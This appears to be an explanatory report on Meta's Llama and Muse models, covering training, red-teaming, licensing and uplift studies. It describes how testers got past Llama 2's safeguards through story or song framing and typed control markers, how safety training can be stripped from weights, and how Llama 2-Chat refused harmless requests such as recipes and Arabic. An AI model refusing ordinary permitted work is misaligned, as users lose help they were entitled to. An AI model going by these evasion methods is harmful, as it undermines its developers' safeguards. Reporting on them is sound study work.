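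When the news broke, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to such warnings that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count websites full of AI-written spam, because the people behind them did not intend harm, so part of the disagreement was about what counts as misuse. The disagreement was also hard to settle with evidence, since a scammer running LLaMA at home leaves no logs with Meta, and a phishing email rarely shows which model wrote it. The lack of documented cases in the first weeks was therefore only limited reassurance, and cases of abuse did come to light later.

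Presser compared the alarm with the reaction to GPT-2, which people had also called dangerous and which had caused no widespread harm four years later. He expected the technology's benefits to exceed its harms by at least ten to one, though he gave no calculation. He imagined assistants on people's own laptops that would read their email and make their appointments, and personal tutors for children. He acknowledged that scammers could use the same tools to phone elderly people all day and trick them out of their savings, but he thought bad actors usually lacked the talent and patience.

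Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that because nobody fully knows what a new model can do, each wide release is "rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". The GPT-2 comparison does not answer this argument. On this view, wide release could be reckless even if LLaMA turned out to be harmless, because a later, stronger model might not be. Presser partly agreed. He expected that open access to such models might become dangerous within the next ten years, but he wrote that "we're not there yet".

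The benefits were easier to see, but not all of them came from the leak. Meta had designed its application process for university researchers like those behind Alpaca, and it could have supported their work without making LLaMA available to everyone. The leak mattered more for llama.cpp, which was of little use to people without the weights, and for hobbyists whom Meta would probably have turned down. Di Ferrante thought open models would also help prevent OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only companies able to offer advanced AI.

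Biderman worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and the researchers they share models with. She told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share models responsibly, releasing them would become harder for everyone. But in July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 and let anyone who accepted its license download the weights.

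## Llama 2: open weights for commercial use

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. LLaMA had been for noncommercial research only, but businesses could put Llama 2 into their products for free, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. People no longer had to be researchers to download the model, but they still had to request it and sign a consent form, according to the OSAI Index, which compares the openness of AI models.

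Meta launched the models with Microsoft as its "preferred partner". Microsoft (2023) offered them on Azure, its cloud service, alongside OpenAI's models, and Azure customers could use its tools for filtering content. Microsoft said developers could also fine-tune the models on their own Windows PCs.

### Meta's reasons

After the LLaMA leak, two senators asked Meta whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. Meta nevertheless released the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for commercial use. In its announcement, Meta (2023) cited more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA and argued that businesses and researchers should have tools they could not afford to build. It also claimed that openness was safer because outside developers would test the models and find problems quickly, and Meta could learn from how developers used the models and fix vulnerabilities.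 It named React and PyTorch as precedents, two programming tools that it had made open source and that became industry standards.

*Llama We Doing This Again*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objected that flaws in software are different from flaws in models. People who run ordinary software want its security holes closed, so it helps if outsiders can find them. But someone who wants a model to write scams benefits from the flaw that allows it and will not install the fix. This objection is good for deliberate misuse but weaker for faults that annoy users themselves, such as false answers, because those users have a reason to accept a correction.

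Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave further reasons for releasing the models openly in *Llama 2*, including that other companies would not have to repeat the training, which had taken 3.3 million processor-hours. They trained the models on 2 trillion tokens, 40 percent more than LLaMA, and doubled the length of text the models could take in at once. The largest model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, except at programming.

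| Test | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 68.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 56.8% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval, writing short programs | 29.9% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

People who compared the largest chat version with ChatGPT preferred Llama 2's answers 36 percent of the time and called 31.5 percent of the pairs a tie. The questions included no programming or reasoning, which probably helped Llama 2. Still, Interconnects' *Llama 2* judged the model to be the first open one on ChatGPT's level outside programming.

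### How Meta trained the chat versions

Meta had released Galactica and LLaMA only as base models. It released each size of Llama 2 both as a base model and as Llama 2-Chat, a version trained further to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Ross Taylor, who had led the work on Galactica, co-wrote the Llama 2 paper.

The further training began with 27,540 example answers, most to ordinary questions and some to requests meant to provoke a harmful reply. The model soon wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, so after a few thousand safety examples the team stopped asking people to write answers and asked them to compare the model's answers instead.

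Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and marked which was better and by how much. For the safety comparisons, annotators tried to provoke unsafe answers on subjects such as crime, hatred or medical advice, and then chose the safer answer. Both answers were unsafe in 35 percent of these comparisons. The team gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Interconnects estimated that the comparisons would have cost about $25 million at market rates.

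The team used the comparisons to train reward models, which automate the annotators' judgment. A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a score, r(x, y). If annotators preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher. The team also required a wider gap between the scores when annotators had called one answer significantly better.

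Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. For example, a clear account of how people set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. In the last stage of training, Meta used the safety score if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The tags mattered because the 0.15 threshold alone caught only 55 percent of unsafe answers on Meta's test set.

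The team then improved the chat model through five versions. The largest model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team trained all model sizes on the highest-scoring ones. For the final version, the team added a method that adjusts the model directly toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Annotators kept comparing answers from the newest version, since a reward model becomes less accurate as the chat model's answers change. One side effect of the repeated training was that the third version got worse at rhyming, so the team had to put the best answers from earlier rounds back into the training data.

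To make the model cautious by default, the team also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of risky prompts, which produced safer answers. They then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. This could make good answers vague, so the team kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

Touvron and colleagues hoped their detailed account would let others reproduce and improve on this training. But according to the OSAI Index, Meta did not release its preference data, so anyone repeating the work had to collect their own.

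### Red-teaming and its results

More than 350 Meta employees, contractors and staff of outside firms red-teamed the models over several months. They included experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They found that early versions would often produce harmful content if the request was for a song or story, or was phrased in positive language. Meta used their conversations with the models in the next round of training.

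Red-teamers testing the 7-billion-parameter model at first found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that led to a forbidden answer. After several rounds, they found 0.45. A tester could still get past the safeguards, but needed more than two hours on average, up from about half an hour.

The chat training had larger effects on other measurements. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for hateful text about different groups, the share of toxic outputs from the largest model fell from 24.6 percent before the training to 0.01 percent after it. An early chat version wrote a scam email asking for $10,000, and the final version refused. One of the senators' complaints in June had been that LLaMA would write a similar begging note.

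Meta also had people rate the models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. The LessWrong review read the results as showing violations in about 4 percent of Llama 2-Chat's answers and 7 percent of ChatGPT's. It attributed the difference to extreme caution, expressing doubt that Meta had become better than OpenAI at resisting attacks. Touvron and colleagues warned that their content standards probably favored their own model, so the comparison with ChatGPT is weaker evidence than the change in Llama 2 itself.

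All these figures describe Llama 2-Chat as Meta shipped it. The LessWrong reviewer pointed out that the red-teamers had only typed prompts, which is a realistic test of a hosted model but not of one that users can fine-tune. Meta also released the base models, which had no safety training. It had left toxic text in their training data, partly so that developers could use them to detect hate speech. It warned developers to do significant safety tuning before deploying them, but someone who wanted a model that never refused could start from one of these. Researchers soon found that anyone with the weights could also cheaply remove the safety training from the chat versions.

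Meta tested whether Llama 2 would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Touvron and colleagues reported that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". The mitigation might be enough for a hosted model, but a user of an open model can undo its refusals. Because the user cannot easily add knowledge that the model lacks, the reassurance depends mostly on the findings having been marginal.

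### The withheld 34-billion-parameter model

Meta trained a fourth size of Llama 2, with 34 billion parameters, and published its test scores but not its weights. Meta said in a footnote to the paper that it was delaying the release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". This is the clearest early case of Meta holding back a release for a safety check.

Little suggests that the model was unusually dangerous. It was less capable than the 70-billion-parameter version, which Meta did release. Raters found violations in 4.45 percent of its answers to the troublesome prompts, compared with 3.88 percent for Falcon, a rival open model that gave shorter and less helpful answers. It scored better on a test of truthfulness than any other size of Llama 2-Chat. LLM Reference's *Llama 2 34B (Unreleased)*, an entry in an online catalogue of models, claims that the model fell short of expectations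 on safety, but the footnote mentions only a lack of time.

The delay left users without a convenient model size. At two bytes per parameter, the delayed model's weights would have taken up 68 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte processor, while the largest model needs two.

The check kept the general 34-billion-parameter model private, but Meta did release a model derived from it. In August 2023 it published Code Llama, a family of programming models made by training Llama 2 further on computer code, including one with 34 billion parameters. Meta red-teamed the family before release and reported that this model solved 53.7 percent of the HumanEval problems. The withheld base model had solved 22.6 percent. Microsoft's catalogue still offered Meta's instruction-following version, *CodeLlama-34b-Instruct-hf*, in January 2026.

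### Refusals of harmless requests

Llama 2-Chat also refused requests it should have answered. It would not give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it misread the request as being about cocaine. Asked how to make "a bomb drink" for a party, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous. Touvron and colleagues published these examples and admitted that in some instances their safety tuning "goes too far".

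In one experiment, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and on varying amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model refused harmless requests more often. When asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, the version trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish, and the version trained with half the safety data called the question "inappropriate and offensive".

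The paper put false refusals at about 0.05 percent. The LessWrong reviewer did not believe this, but a commenter replied that the figure covered only Meta's set of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that the team had chosen because they looked dangerous. Users soon shared worse examples, including a refusal to speak Arabic because of the language's history and associations. That refusal came from a copy run by the search company Perplexity, and the reviewer cautioned that Perplexity's own setup might have caused it.

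Llama 2's false refusals came partly from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, and not only from the weights. Meta's evaluation prompt told the model to be helpful "while being safe" and to avoid anything harmful, unethical, toxic or dangerous. Meta's sample code also added a system prompt by default. After complaints, Meta advised developers to remove it and changed the code, according to a copy of the notice on OpenI, a Chinese platform for sharing AI projects. In the notice, Meta mentioned "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as one cause of false refusals.

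The notice also covered a security flaw in Meta's scripts, which had let users type the special markers that mark off system instructions. Some people had used them to get around the safeguards. Meta corrected the scripts, told developers to strip the markers from users' messages, and advised them to keep running a separate safety filter.

Meta could make both changes only in its own sample code. Anyone else running Llama 2 had to learn of the advice and edit their own software, and people using another company's Llama 2 chatbot depended on that company to do this. Removing the system prompt also did not remove the caution that Meta had trained into the weights, though Meta planned to release updated chat models.

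The commenter on the LessWrong review noted that "uncensored" copies without the safety training were already easy to find, and expected needless refusals to push ordinary users toward them. If that happened often, Meta's extra caution would have made Llama 2 less safe in practice, because people with harmless questions would have switched to a model that refused nothing.

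## The Llama licenses: what they forbid and who can enforce them

Meta released Llama 2 under its own license, the Llama 2 Community License, and has revised it for later versions. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, written for developers by the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, classes the Llama 2 license as a proprietary license that permits most uses. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), people may use, copy, modify and share the models for free, and they own the changes they make. In return they accept conditions, some of which have changed since 2023.

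| Term | Llama 2, July 2023 | Llama 3, April 2024 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Llama 4, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Need Meta's permission | Need Meta's permission | Need Meta's permission | Need Meta's permission |
| Credit | Copyright notice with each copy | Notice, and "Built with Meta Llama 3" | Notice, and "Built with Llama" | Notice, and "Built with Llama" |
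| Training other language models on outputs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
| Companies and residents of the EU | Same rights as others | Same rights as others | Same rights as others | No rights in the multimodal models |

### Company size, credit and training on outputs

The Llama 2 license (Meta, 2023) restricts any company whose products, including those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. The count includes people who don't use Llama. A company above the threshold has no rights under the license until Meta grants them, and Meta may refuse. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals, and found it ironic that Zuckerberg praised open source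 the same day.

The count happens once for each version, so a company that passes 700 million users one year after a release can keep using that release but needs permission for the next one.

The duty to give credit grew with Llama 3, whose license requires anyone who builds a product on the model to display a credit line prominently, as have the licenses since. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says a credit in the first few sentences of an announcement is prominent enough, but one in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article is not.

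The biggest change to the licenses came with Llama 3.1, when Meta began letting developers use the models' outputs to improve other language models. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses had forbidden this. A developer who trains a new model on text written by Llama 3.1 must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name before distributing it, even if the model contains none of Meta's weights.

Meta may terminate the license of anyone who breaches any of its terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. The Llama 4 license and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also end automatically for anyone who sues Meta or another company claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. A publisher that sued over Meta's training data would therefore lose its right to use Llama. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about the license.

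### Who may use the multimodal models in the EU

With Llama 3.2 in September 2024, Meta began to deny people who live in the European Union, and companies with their principal place of business there, rights in its multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Microsoft's catalogue entry for one of the Llama 4 models, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, repeats this exclusion and notes that it does not apply to end users.

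The exclusion, which Meta explains through examples, has the odd result of keeping the models from European developers more than from the European public. A company based outside the EU can build a product on the multimodal models, even using developers in its European office, and sell it to customers in the EU. An EU resident employed by such a company may use the models on the job but not for a private project at home. A company based in Berlin cannot build the same product, although it can buy it from an American competitor.

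### What the acceptable use policy forbids

Each Llama license incorporates an acceptable use policy, so breaking the policy also breaks the license. Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids generating spam or fake reviews, impersonating someone without consent, or passing off the model's output as written by a human. It also requires developers to tell users about known dangers of their AI systems.

Other parts of the policy cover violence, harassment, the misuse of personal data and the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law. The policy also forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. In one of Meta's examples, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid, but it may use the model for work unrelated to running the grid.

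Some of the rules are broader than they first appear. Meta defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that "is intended to (or does) mislead", so a user who misled readers by publishing a language model's plausible mistake in good faith would seem to break the rule.

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, compared the policies of several AI companies in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They found that developers had built no technical safeguards against some of the uses they forbid, leaving the written terms as the only protection. For instance, models did not refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice even where the developer's terms restricted it.

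Meta has presented the policy itself as a safeguard. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency asked whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice. Meta replied that this risk was why the Llama 2 policy prohibited specific high-risk uses, and that it had also published guides to responsible use.

The policy also bans military uses, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Meta also invites researchers, government agencies and their partners to request permission for uses that the license or policy prohibits, and it decides case by case.

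### The dispute over "open source"

The Llama licenses do not meet the Open Source Initiative's requirement that anyone be allowed to use the work for any purpose, because they treat very large companies differently and forbid some uses. The exclusion of Europeans gave another group fewer rights.

Meta has replied to the Initiative that there is no single definition of open-source AI, because older definitions do not fit today's models. It has a point about the older definitions. Mondaq's *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses* explains that software licenses deal mainly with code. People who want to study or change an AI model may also need its weights and training data, so it is hard to say what a developer has to release.

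Meta's Llama licenses include a user threshold and a list of forbidden uses, but an AI model can be licensed without either. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, has drafted a license for AI models that lets people use the model and everything released with it without restriction. Its main condition is that they keep the license and the original notices with any copies. Meta could have written something similar. Meta is more careful in its FAQ than in its announcements. When the FAQ addresses whether Llama is open source, it describes the license as "a bespoke commercial license".

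In the EU, the open-source label has legal consequences. Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A model that poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, loses the exemption whatever its license. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license normally doesn't count as open source for this purpose if it sets a user threshold or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. The guidelines leave some room for narrow restrictions meant to protect safety. Meta's commercial threshold is therefore a clearer obstacle to the exemption than, for example, its ban on helping terrorists.

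### Whether there is a contract

Meta's simplest legal claim against someone who breaks these terms is breach of contract. People who download Llama from Meta must click to accept the license, and US courts readily enforce such agreements. Most will even enforce terms that a website only links to, if visitors have reasonable notice of them.

A contract binds only the people who enter into it, but people often get open-weight models from someone other than the developer. Henderson and Lemley point out that users regularly re-upload copies with the license changed or missing, and that others can download these copies without agreeing to any terms.

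Meta tried to write the license so that it would also bind people who get a copy of the model from someone else. Anyone who shares a copy must include the license, and anyone who uses any part of the model supposedly accepts the terms by doing so. If someone shares a copy without the license, Meta may have a claim against that person, but it has a much weaker one against the recipient, who can say they never saw any terms.

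Meta made a related argument in court when it accused Bright Data, which collects information from websites, of breaching the terms of Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the public information without logging in or having an account subject to the terms.

The old rule on outputs was even harder to enforce against people who had never accepted the license. A Llama 2 user could post the model's answers online, and a competitor could collect them for training without any agreement with Meta.

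### Whether copyright protects the weights

Copyright would fill this gap, because it binds even people who never agreed to a license. Open-source software licenses rely on it. A programmer who owns the copyright in code can let people copy it on certain conditions, and can sue anyone who copies it without meeting them for infringement. This works only if a copyright exists, and Henderson and Lemley think model weights probably have none in the United States.

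One reason is that US copyright law requires a human author. The Copyright Office has refused to register pictures and text that an AI system produced from a prompt, because the user did not control how the system carried out the instructions. It compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Meta's engineers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the model's billions of numbers without anyone deciding what each one should be.

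Another reason is that copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation, however someone writes it down. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so a court could regard them as purely functional.

The best counterargument is that copyright protects ordinary software, even though programs usually reach users as ones and zeros that few people could read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer first wrote such a program in a readable language, and a computer then translated it. Weights have no such human-written original. That is a real difference, but a judge might still be reluctant to leave such an expensive product unprotected.

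A developer could also argue that the weights are a compilation of its training data. US copyright law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged the material creatively, and taking most of the public web is unlikely to qualify. The argument would also be dangerous for Meta, which would have to claim that its models contain their training data while defending itself against lawsuits from authors.

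The software that runs a model has a stronger claim to copyright, but users can replace it, as they did when they ran LLaMA with llama.cpp.

Without a copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract alone, and federal law may limit that too. The doctrine of preemption bars state law, including contract law, from creating rights equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that contracts are different because they require agreement, and many courts have followed that ruling. Other courts have recently become more willing to strike down contracts that restrict the copying of unprotected material. Henderson and Lemley see this risk in the Second and Sixth Circuits and perhaps in the Ninth, which includes California, whose courts Meta chose.

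Some terms of the Llama licenses would be harder to enforce than others. Restrictions on copying are the most likely to be preempted. Restrictions on competition have a further weakness, since courts have refused to enforce copyrights when the owner used a license to keep customers from competing. The old ban on training rival models was therefore among the weaker parts of the licenses, and Meta probably gave up little legal protection by dropping it. A narrow rule against a harmful use, such as generating spam, is more likely to be enforceable, at least against someone who clicked to accept the license.

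### Finding a breach and stopping it

Even with a good legal claim, Meta would have to find the breach. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out, unless they send it to Meta or publish it. It therefore depends largely on others to notice violations, and its acceptable use policy gives people ways to report them. A missing "Built with Llama" notice on a public website is much easier to spot than a scammer's private copy of the model.

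If Meta learns of a breach, its immediate remedy is to terminate the license, but the user's copy of the model still runs. By contrast, when OpenAI found that a developer had used its hosted models to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, it banned the developer's account, which stopped any further use through that account. Meta must either rely on the user to delete the model or persuade a court to order its deletion. It can also ask websites to remove public copies. It tried this after the LLaMA leak but, according to Henderson and Lemley, gave up as the copies spread and people contested its notices.

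As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. They doubt that cost explains this, since many developers are among the richest companies in the world and some lawyers would take the worst cases for free. There were also obvious cases to bring, since many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its license forbade. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but under California's law against unfair business practices rather than the license.

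Henderson and Lemley conclude that companies have probably avoided suing because their legal position is uncertain. Companies may also have held back because losing would show every user that their terms were unenforceable, while an untested license can still influence cautious people.

Lawmakers can strengthen a license by backing it with a statute. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to build a hidden marker into AI-generated content, and to require by contract that licensees preserve the system's ability to add it. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the marker must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. Enforcement still depends on someone discovering the breach.

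Henderson and Lemley would prefer lawmakers to ban harmful uses directly. They worry that enforceable corporate terms would also let companies threaten researchers and block competitors. Midjourney, an image-generator company, threatened in its terms to collect money from users whose copyright infringement cost it money. At the time, researchers were testing whether such models could reproduce copyrighted work, and Midjourney removed the wording after they complained.

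### A foreign military laboratory

Meta's policy forbids a military laboratory outside the United States from fine-tuning Llama to analyze intelligence reports, unless the laboratory has an exception. Researchers linked to China's army fine-tuned Llama in much the same way to make ChatBIT.

If an employee downloaded the model from Meta and clicked to accept the license, Meta could argue that the laboratory had agreed to it. If the laboratory got the files from a colleague or another website, Meta would have to rely on copyright, and would first have to convince a court that copyright protects weights. A foreign court might apply different rules, but scholars have raised similar doubts about whether weights are protected by copyright under Canadian and EU law.

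Meta would also have to learn about the project. The laboratory could do all the training on its own computers, so Meta might find out only if the researchers published a paper. Meta could then terminate the license and demand that the laboratory delete the model. If the laboratory refused, Meta would have to sue in California, where the laboratory might claim immunity as part of a foreign state. Even if Meta won, the laboratory could ignore the judgment unless it had property or partners within the court's reach. The Llama licenses also require users to follow trade laws, but only governments can enforce those laws against a foreign army.

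The ban would have more effect on an American defense contractor, which has property in the United States, lawyers who read licenses and a government customer that expects it to follow the rules. Meta's original military ban was therefore better at keeping Llama out of American defense projects than out of foreign ones. The November 2024 exception corrected that imbalance but did not make the ban more effective abroad.

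### The licenses of the open Muse models

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026 under a much simpler license than the Llama licenses. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) identifies it as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose if they keep the required notices with their copies. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" license as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

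Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source organization OpenUK, agreed that Glimmer had a true open-source license with no commercial restrictions. But she did not consider the model fully open source, because Meta had released the weights without the training data and code (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so using Glimmer to write scam emails doesn't violate the license, though it may be illegal. Meta probably lost little power over scammers by omitting such a list, because the Llama policy was so hard to enforce. But it can't cite a use-policy violation when asking a website to take down a harmful version of the model.

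Meta set stricter terms for the open version of Muse Spark, an 816-billion-parameter model. It released the weights under a new Muse Model License on 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The main commercial condition applies to companies that, with their affiliates, have had more than $20 million in revenue over the previous 12 months. They must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before offering the model to customers as an online service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Developers may still train smaller models on Muse Spark's outputs.

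The new revenue threshold applies to far more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million users, but it restricts only the sale of access to the model, whereas companies above Llama's limit needed Meta's permission to use Llama at all. It is also based on the past 12 months rather than a single release date, so a growing company can cross it later. According to Financial Express, the aim is to stop cloud companies from profiting freely from Meta's research. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, uses licenses that let such companies sell access without a revenue limit.

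Meta has a better chance of enforcing this condition than its rules against misuse. A company that sells access to Muse Spark has to advertise it, so Meta can easily find out. The company also has money to lose and may want early access to Meta's next model. Meta would still face the same doubts about copyright if the company had obtained the files without accepting the license.

The revenue condition probably puts the model outside the EU's open-source exemption. Glimmer's license has no such problem.

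The Muse Model License also forbids certain uses, but Meta can detect them no better than it could with Llama. TechCentral.ie reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, expects developers in China to use the open Muse Spark and regards foreign adoption as a good outcome. Once those developers have the weights, Meta will not be able to tell which of them work for the military.

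## Llama 3: an open model close to the frontier

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models in April 2024, nine months after Llama 2, and three more versions by the end of the year.

| Release | Sizes, in billions of parameters | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 8 and 70 | Far more training text than Llama 2; meant for use in English |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 | Eight languages; inputs of up to 128,000 tokens |
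| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | 1, 3, 11 and 90 | First Llama models to take in images; small models for phones |
| Llama 3.3, December 2024 | 70 | Text only; performance similar to the 405-billion-parameter model, according to Meta |

The largest of these, Llama 3.1 405B, came out on 23 July 2024. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Llama 2 had come close only to GPT-3.5, when OpenAI already had GPT-4.

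### Training and test scores

Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the largest Llama 2 model took about a fiftieth of that.

The team chose the model's size by extrapolating from smaller models. It trained models of up to 16 billion parameters on fixed budgets of computation and noted which size predicted text best for each budget. The best amount of training text grew roughly as C^0.53, where C is the number of operations, so doubling the computation means using about 44 percent more text and 39 percent more parameters. Meta's full budget was nearly 4,000 times the largest in these experiments, and for that budget the formula gave an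 optimal size of 402 billion parameters.

Training used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them caused by faulty hardware, but only three times did staff have to do significant work by hand. OPT-175B had needed far more manual restarts, even though it was trained on many fewer processors. To keep training stable, the team also kept a design that uses every parameter for every token, instead of a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters for each token.

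In July 2024 the finished model scored close to the best hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 87.3% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| HumanEval, writing short programs | 89.0% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| MATH, competition problems | 73.8% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
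| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 96.8% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 88.6% | 85.6% | 88.0% |

Meta compiled these figures itself, and newer models have since far outperformed all three. Still, the change from Llama 2 was large. Llama 2 had trailed GPT-4 by 37 points on HumanEval, while the 405B model trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 3. Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, agreed on the day of the release that the model's scores were comparable to those of its closed rivals. This counts against the view that Meta released its models openly only because it was behind.

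Few people could run the 405-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight H100s can hold, so Meta spread the model over two servers. Meta claimed in *The future of AI* (2024), published that December, that Llama 3.3 performed similarly with 70 billion parameters, at a fraction of the cost. Willison had already run a model of that size on an Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. If Meta's claim is right, performance that had required two servers was possible five months later on a computer an enthusiast might own.

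### Would the model help hackers?

Before the release, Meta ran two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. In both, people without the model could search the internet, so the studies measured marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow.

For the first study, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each participant tried to take control of two practice machines on Hack The Box, a site for hacking exercises, with one hour for each machine. They could use a search engine for the first, and for the second they also had an unmoderated copy of the 405B model in a chat window. The team recorded how many of four phases each person completed: finding the services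 running on the machine, finding a weakness, breaking in, and gaining full control.

With the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases and were about nine minutes faster per phase, while experts completed 6 percent fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, because results varied widely from person to person. No novice gained full control of a machine, with or without the model.

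Everyone used the model in the second hour, after practicing on a similar task in the first, so the results could make the model look more useful than it was. Giving half of the participants the model first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the model. Wan and colleagues did vary which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines should cancel out. Other problems could make the model look less useful. Some sessions ran into participants' meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete ones.

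The study was also small, and Wan and colleagues acknowledged that "only large effect sizes can be detected". By a rough calculation, a standard test comparing two results from each of 31 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain of about (1.96 + 0.84)/√31, or half the standard deviation of the individual gains. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a 95 percent chance for research of this kind, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That would require a gain of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A real improvement of 22 percent among novices would have looked the same as Meta's result.

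Wan and colleagues also tested the model without a human attacker. It could scan a network and find open ports, but it never broke in. In simulated conversations meant to trick someone into opening a malicious file, four human judges rated it slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo and clearly more persuasive than Mixtral 8x22B, another open model. These results support Meta's conclusion that the release added little to what attackers already had, at least for someone using the model as released. Wan and colleagues noted that fine-tuning or better software around the model might produce a more capable attacker, but left those tests for later.

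### Would it help with chemical or biological weapons?

In the second study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training in science or operations, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet, while the remaining teams also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running calculations, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then graded each plan on its accuracy, detail, and chances of escaping detection and succeeding, at every stage from acquiring the agent to delivering it.

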